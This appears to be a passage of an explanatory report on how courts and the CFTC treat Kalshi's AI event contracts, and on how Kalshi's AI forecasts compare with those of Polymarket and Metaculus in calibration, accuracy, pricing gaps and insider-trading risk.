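Nevada's victory has had little practical effect. Kalshi asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and that request put the ruling on hold at the start of the football season (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi's En Banc Petition Freezes the Ninth Circuit Ruling for Football Season*). In December, Kalshi was asking the court to extend the hold while the company prepared its own petition to the Supreme Court.

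### The CFTC rewrites its rules

The CFTC fought Kalshi's election contracts and, in 2024, proposed to treat every contract involving a listed activity as automatically contrary to the public interest. It has reversed course under Chairman Michael Selig, withdrawing the proposal in February 2026. Selig called it a "frolic into merit regulation" (CFTC, 2026). The replacement, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), appeared in June. It defines gaming and specifies when a contract "involves" an activity.

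In October the agency proposed adding event contracts to the definition of a swap and issued a second rule that excludes licensed sportsbooks from it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The second rule addresses the objection that Kalshi's reading makes every sportsbook illegal. Under this rule, the same bet on the same game is a swap on Kalshi but gambling at a bookmaker. That distinction is consistent with Mansour's argument about market structure but hard to find in the words of the statute.

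Even if the CFTC adopts the October proposal, courts need not follow it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agencies that administer them. The Ninth Circuit panel likewise held that it could decide what a swap is.

On December 4 the CFTC approved the final version of the June rule, which replaces the flat ban in Regulation 40.11 with a two-step test. The agency first asks whether a contract involves a listed activity. Under the new definition, it does only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). This is close to Cobb's reasoning in the election case. If the contract does involve a listed activity, the agency decides whether it is contrary to the public interest. According to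 CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the agency weighs the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging, in a review that must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days.

Under the CFTC's final rule, most contracts on the overall results of professional and college sports are likely to pass if the exchange uses verifiable results and watches for abuse. The rule bars contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, particular actions by individual players, sports below college level, and casino games of chance such as slot machines. These details come from *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026).

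The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*, so no earlier than February 2027. Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann has already cited it to the Ninth Circuit. He wrote that the panel had "relied heavily" on the old ban and had said its holding on that point would last only until the CFTC amended the regulation. He argues that the new rule makes the point "moot".

Havemann is right about the second ground of the ruling. But the first ground, that sports bets are not swaps under the statute, is unaffected because a CFTC regulation cannot change a statute. The new rule might matter most to Judge Lee, who relied on the ban to avoid a question that troubled him. Even if he changed his mind, Nevada would still have two votes.

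### Where this leaves AI contracts

None of these rulings concerns an AI contract, so applying them to one requires inference. Kalshi certified its contract on an OpenAI claim of AGI as a swap, and its other AI contracts depend on the same federal license. If courts adopt the Third Circuit's broad reading, the AI contracts are probably safe. The definition of a swap requires only a "potential" consequence, and first place on the Arena leaderboard can bring a developer customers and investors. But it is hard to name an event that would fail that standard, which concerned the Ninth Circuit.

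On a narrower reading, some of the contracts are more clearly swaps than others. Contracts on the price of computing have the strongest claim, since they are useful for hedging. A new model's release or an announcement of AGI by OpenAI would also be an occurrence with plain commercial effects. The top-model contract is easier to challenge, because a Nevada judge held in another exchange's case that contracts "on the outcome of live events" are not swaps, and a leaderboard position is the outcome of a contest between models. Kalshi could answer that businesses, unlike with a football score, use the ranking to choose products. Contracts on benchmark thresholds fall in between, because reaching 60% on Humanity's Last Exam is an occurrence, but its effect on anyone's income is hard to trace.

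Whether an event contract is a swap could also depend on why people trade it. When the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first defined swaps in detail, they left out consumer transactions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* argues that this exclusion covers bets made for entertainment, and therefore most of what Kalshi lists. Few companies can be hedging much in the thinly traded top-model market, so a court that looked for real hedging there might not find it.

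Contracts on IPOs raise a different problem. Federal law treats some contracts on events at a single company as security-based swaps if the event directly affects the company's finances, and the SEC, rather than the CFTC, regulates those swaps. An IPO by Anthropic or OpenAI would bring in billions of dollars, so a contract on one could be a derivative and still fall outside the CFTC's authority.

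Kalshi might also defend an AI contract as a transaction in an excluded commodity, a category that includes events with an economic consequence. But the event must be "beyond the control of the parties", according to the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. An OpenAI executive trading on whether OpenAI will announce AGI would make that condition harder to meet. Barring such people from trading therefore strengthens the contract's legal position and makes the market fairer.

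Regulation 40.11 is less of a threat, since AI is not a listed activity. Under the December rule, a contract on a benchmark score should never reach the public-interest step. A contract on whether hackers will steal an AI company's model weights probably would, because a crime would determine the payout. A contract on the use of an autonomous weapon in a war probably would too.

State law could apply to AI contracts if they lose federal protection. New York's penal law defines gambling to include staking money on a future event outside the bettor's control, which fits a bet on the Arena leaderboard as well as a bet on a game. Michigan's order covers only sports, but Arizona's charges include bets on elections, and Nevada objected in its letter to wagers on "sporting events and other events".

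The Ninth Circuit sent Nevada's challenge to the election contracts back to the trial court. That case may be a better guide to how courts will treat AI contracts than any of the sports rulings, because the judge will have to apply the narrow definition of a swap to something other than a game. Elections plainly have economic consequences, so if election contracts don't meet that definition, the top-model contract probably doesn't either.

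States have had little reason to pursue AI contracts directly. Kalshi certified some of them a year before it offered sports contracts, and they bring in little money and don't compete with licensed bookmakers. It is more likely that a state will force Kalshi out altogether, or that Kalshi will leave to avoid prosecution. Its AI markets would then lose their traders in that state, and many of those markets already have few traders.

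## What Kalshi's prices add to AI forecasting beside Metaculus and Polymarket

People can often find a probability for an AI event on Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus, but the three numbers may differ. Some of the difference comes from how each site produces its number, and some comes from questions that look alike but have different conditions.

### How the other two produce a number

Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction", the median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. If five users give an event 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the unweighted median is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the user at 90% moves to 99%. On Kalshi, that user could keep buying until the price rose or her money ran out. A confident trader therefore has more influence on Kalshi, whether she is well informed or just has a lot of money. Metaculus has also calculated a second figure that gives more weight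 to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, to correct for common biases in human judgment.

Polymarket's traders, like Kalshi's, buy and sell shares that pay $1 or nothing. Its main site uses a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and a public ledger records each trade under a pseudonymous address. Unlike Kalshi, Polymarket settles its markets through a system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle, according to the comparison site Prediction Hunt. Accounts on an approved list propose outcomes and put up a deposit. Anyone can dispute a proposal, and it stands if nobody does. If a dispute persists, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer. No single company makes the final decision, but token holders may have bet on the outcome they are judging.

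Most of Polymarket's AI contracts are short-term. Struct's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model for coding on March 31* lists some that traded in June 2026. One, on whether a particular Claude model would be the best on June 13, had $141,000 of volume. Another, on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month, had $1.97 million. Kalshi has many similar contracts with less money in them, but a few of its contracts, such as the one on OpenAI claiming AGI, run to 2030.

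Metaculus has questions with longer horizons and covers more of the causes of AI progress. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from it, with horizons from six months to more than six years, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). The questions covered computing power, research publications and economic measures as well as benchmarks. But a Metaculus forecast may draw on few people. The median AI question had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for other questions, according to *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*.

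Kalshi and Polymarket need outcomes they can check quickly, so they rely on leaderboards and company announcements. Metaculus can use longer conditions. Kalshi's AGI contract pays if OpenAI claims to have achieved AGI, whereas a long-running Metaculus question on AGI requires a system to pass a set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car. Those tests are closer to what people usually mean by AGI, but it is harder to establish that a system has passed them all.

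The precise wording of a market's rules also has to be kept on record. In *From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to reconstruct the rules of 25 Kalshi markets and found the current text for all of them, but no datable earlier version for any. Someone looking at an old price may therefore not be able to tell exactly which rules applied when traders set it.

### Accuracy on other subjects

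Two measures of accuracy matter here. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven of them happen:

squared error when the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; when it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

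Brier score: (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

She is perfectly calibrated, but her score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the other three would score 0.01.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested Kalshi's calibration on 64.7 million trades in 210,608 contracts, from July 2021 to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before the contract closed, Le fitted the equation

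logit(probability of the event) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which makes favorites too cheap and long shots too expensive. An earlier study of Kalshi by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan also found overpriced long shots.

Political contracts were the worst calibrated. Between two days and a month before closing, their slope b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Sports prices were close to correct in the last two days but had a slope of 1.74 more than a month before closing. Weather prices in the last hour were instead too extreme, with a slope of 0.69.

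Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month out. With a slope of 1.32 and an intercept of 0, a 70-cent price implies a probability of about 75%, and a 10-cent price about 5%. Le's six subjects do not include AI or technology, and when Le left one subject out and tried to predict its slopes from the others, the predictions were poor. There is therefore little basis for applying this correction to an AI contract.

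Elections allow a comparison between sites. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the 2024 American elections, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. In the last month of the presidential race, Polymarket had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That comparison depends on a single outcome, Donald Trump's win, so any forecaster who gave him a higher chance got a better score. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in the seven battleground states and nineteen Senate races, which is more persuasive evidence.

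Kalshi did worse on 24 House districts, where it opened contracts six days before the election, scoring 0.241 to 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model. Traders had put only $236,000 into the 24 contracts, about $10,000 each. Crane and Strumpf caution that six days is too short to separate the effect of thin trading from a bad week. Still, Kalshi's top-model market looks far more like the House contracts than the presidential ones, on which traders spent $168 million, because its small monthly volume is spread over several models.

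The exchanges rank differently when measured by the share of their markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets in the 2024 election cycle, in which 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's did so. PredictIt, a small exchange that limits how much each person can stake, beat both, although it came behind them in Crane and Strumpf's presidential comparison. Clinton and Huang's measure ignores how confident each forecast was, and the two studies cover different contests, so neither supports a general claim that one exchange is more accurate.

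Kalshi's best results may be on economic data. Its markets predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey of economists, according to a Federal Reserve study by Diercks, Katz and Wright that Crane and Strumpf cite. Governments publish those figures on a fixed schedule, and many professionals make a living predicting them, but few AI contracts have either advantage.

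### Contracts that end years away

Le does not settle why prices are too close to 50% when markets are far from closing. One likely cause is the cost of tying up money, which also makes the 2030 price of the AGI contract harder to interpret. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 60% chance of happening within three years, and that traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to 1.04³ = $1.125, so a Yes contract is worth at most 60/1.125 = 53.3 cents today and a No contract at most 40/1.125 = 35.6 cents, equivalent to a Yes price of 64.4 cents. When the Yes price is between 53.3 and 64.4 cents, traders gain nothing by buying either contract.

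Interest on the position narrows the range. If Kalshi paid 3% a year on the stake, the divisor would fall from 1.125 to 1 + 1.04³ − 1.03³ = 1.032. The table gives the resulting ranges, before fees, for an event with a 60% chance and for an unlikely one.

| Agreed chance | Interest on the stake | Highest price worth paying for Yes | Yes price above which No is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 53.3¢ | 64.4¢ |
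| 60% | 3% a year | 58.1¢ | 61.2¢ |
| 5% | none | 4.4¢ | 15.6¢ |
| 5% | 3% a year | 4.8¢ | 8.0¢ |

A contract ending around 2030 can therefore trade several cents below the probability traders believe. The distortion is more serious for unlikely events. Without interest, a few enthusiasts could hold the price of a 5% event at 15 cents, because a skeptic would have to lock up 85 cents for three years to earn 15. Metaculus users lock up no money, so its long-range forecasts avoid this distortion, but skeptics there also earn no profit for correcting a mistake.

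### The record on AI questions

The direct evidence on AI questions comes from Metaculus and is old. In a 2023 review of its own AI questions, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 and argued that this was too good to be luck. This score is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but much worse than the 0.126 that Metaculus's track record page once gave for its community forecasts on all subjects, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*.

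Open Philanthropy found a similar gap in the questions it had commissioned, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. These questions were about quantities, and the analysis used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value and about zero when a forecast has no information. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus.

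Metaculus's lower scores on AI questions suggest that a reader should trust its AI forecasts less than the site's overall record would imply. They don't prove that its users know less about AI than about other subjects, because the AI questions may have been harder. Nobody has published a comparable score for Kalshi's AI contracts. A fair comparison of the sites would require enough AI questions with the same wording on each, and few exist.

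### When prices disagree

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched more than 100,000 events across ten prediction platforms from 2018 to 2025. Only about 6% appeared on more than one platform at the same time. Prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2–4% on average, even in busy markets. A trader can profit from such a gap by buying Yes on one platform and No on the other, but has to hold both positions until the event resolves because no clearing house lets her cancel one against the other.

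Larger gaps often mean that the contracts differ. On June 2, 2026, the chance of an OpenAI IPO by September 30 was about 59% on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, according to Dune. Buying No on Kalshi for 41 cents and Yes on Polymarket for 39 would have guaranteed a dollar for 80 cents if the contracts had been identical. But Kalshi's contract requires only an announcement, so if OpenAI had announced an IPO in September and listed its shares in October, both bets would probably have lost.

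The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 produced an even wider gap. OpenAI reached 73% in Polymarket's contest between companies, while GPT-5 High, a version that spends longer on reasoning, reached 32% in Kalshi's contest between models. Google then retook the lead. Some gap was to be expected, because a company is at least as likely to finish first as any one of its models. But if both prices were correct at the same moment, OpenAI's other models together had a 41% chance of finishing first, higher than GPT-5 High's. Part of the gap probably arose because traders were unsure which version of GPT-5 would rank highest on the leaderboard. The rest was probably due to thin trading, Kalshi's stricter rule on ties or a difference in timing.

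Kalshi's prices on a contract about coding models differ from a panel's forecasts. The contract pays on the company whose model has the highest "Coding Average" on December 31, 2026, on LiveBench, a benchmark that changes its questions regularly so that models cannot memorize the answers. Anthropic's price was 49% in March, according to Octagon AI, and 62% in June, according to Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. It was still near 60% in late August, 商傳媒 reported. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then led with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's best model. A panel of eight gave Anthropic a median chance of only 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%.

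The panel is weak evidence that Kalshi's traders were wrong. 商傳媒 calls it an "AI jury" of experts from different fields but names no members, and the Chinese phrase could also describe a panel of AI models. The panel's reasoning was sensible enough. OpenAI had four of the top six places, and seven of the eight panelists thought a new model under its Codex coding brand was the most likely thing to change the race. A two-point lead was also not very safe with four months left.

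The panel also put a 9.5% chance on a company that Kalshi had not listed. This explains little of the disagreement over Anthropic, because excluding unlisted companies raises the panel's figure for Anthropic only from 35.0% to 38.7%. But it does show a weakness in Kalshi's prices, which in March added up to 101% for five listed companies, leaving no probability for an unlisted one.

Prediction Hunt pairs this contract with a Polymarket contract on which company will first reach 1,550 on the Arena leaderboard, and displays an average of 37.8% for Anthropic. The two contracts concern different rankings and different achievements, so the average is not the probability of any event.

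### Insider trading

AI companies know their release dates and test results before anyone else, so their employees can profit by trading contracts on them. According to the magazine Asterisk (2026), which treats the case as insider trading, OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. Outside AI, prosecutors in April charged an American soldier with using classified information about operations in Venezuela to make $400,000 on Polymarket, according to *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets* (Sweet, 2026).

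Kalshi's terms for the LiveBench contract bar LiveBench's staff and anyone with material non-public information from trading it. In June 2026, Kalshi added a risk score for new markets, and it now asks customers where they work before they trade in the riskiest markets. It told Sweet that its screening had stopped at least 100 potential insider trades and that it had referred at least 20 cases to law enforcement or securities regulators. Kalshi said it would block presumptive insiders before they trade, but it also said, somewhat inconsistently, that it would use the employment information only after suspicious activity. Either way, an employee can still pass a tip to a friend who works elsewhere.

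The CFTC's public-interest review weighs the risk of inside information, but few AI contracts would reach it. For the rest, much of the protection against insider trading has to come from Kalshi's own checks, general anti-fraud law and the AI companies' rules for their staff.

Some economists welcome insider trading because it moves prices toward the truth. If outsiders give a model a 40% chance of coming out this month and an engineer who knows the date buys until the price reaches 90 cents, everyone who reads the price is better informed. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defends the exchange on different grounds, saying that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

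Insider trading raises costs for everyone else who trades. Suppose an event has a 50% chance on public information, and one trader in ten knows the outcome. Among people who want to buy Yes, nine in ten have only public information and one in ten knows the event will happen, so it happens 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of the time. A market maker must therefore charge them at least 55 cents to avoid a loss and, by the same reasoning, can pay no more than 45 cents to people who want to sell. If three traders in ten are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents. Many ordinary traders will leave rather than face a 30-cent spread, including some with useful opinions but no inside information.

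Insiders also add the least information on the questions where forecasts are most useful. If an employee's trades move a price two days before a product launch, the public learns of the launch only two days early, and the employee profits from leaking it. Hardly anyone at an AI company knows what models will be able to do in 2030, so insiders have a much smaller advantage on that question.

### Whether the prices are useful

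In *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, a skeptical essay in Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counts dozens of AI markets with about $25 million of volume, mostly on which lab will have the top model on a given date. He judges them "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". For example, a company choosing an AI supplier learns little from a market on which model will win a popularity vote this week.

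He also tested whether more money makes prices more accurate, using contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. After removing sports, cryptocurrency and other categories he considered useless, he had 6,797 markets. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. He found no significant relationship in shorter markets, yet most of the money is on questions that resolve within 90 days.

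The same result gives defenders some support, because the AI contracts that matter most to planners are long ones, where more trading might help. Defenders can also point to Crane and Strumpf's election data, in which people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. Betting with money seems to have given the most influence to people who were trying to be right. It is doubtful that this happens in a market with $100,000 of volume, because a skilled trader can earn little there.

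On the top-model question, Polymarket had about 44 times Kalshi's volume in October, and Kalshi's price adds little except a breakdown by model. Kalshi is more useful on events such as an IPO or an announcement by OpenAI, where the outcome is fairly clear and the price can respond to news within minutes. Metaculus has more relevant questions about what AI will be able to do several years from now, though its record on them is modest.

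The Asterisk author expects people to ask a chatbot instead. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, so he has an interest in that outcome. An experiment in early 2026 gave little evidence that chatbots forecast well. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, in markets that included AI rankings. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. Spreads and fees account for some of the losses, and developers have since released much stronger models, so a new trial could well end differently.
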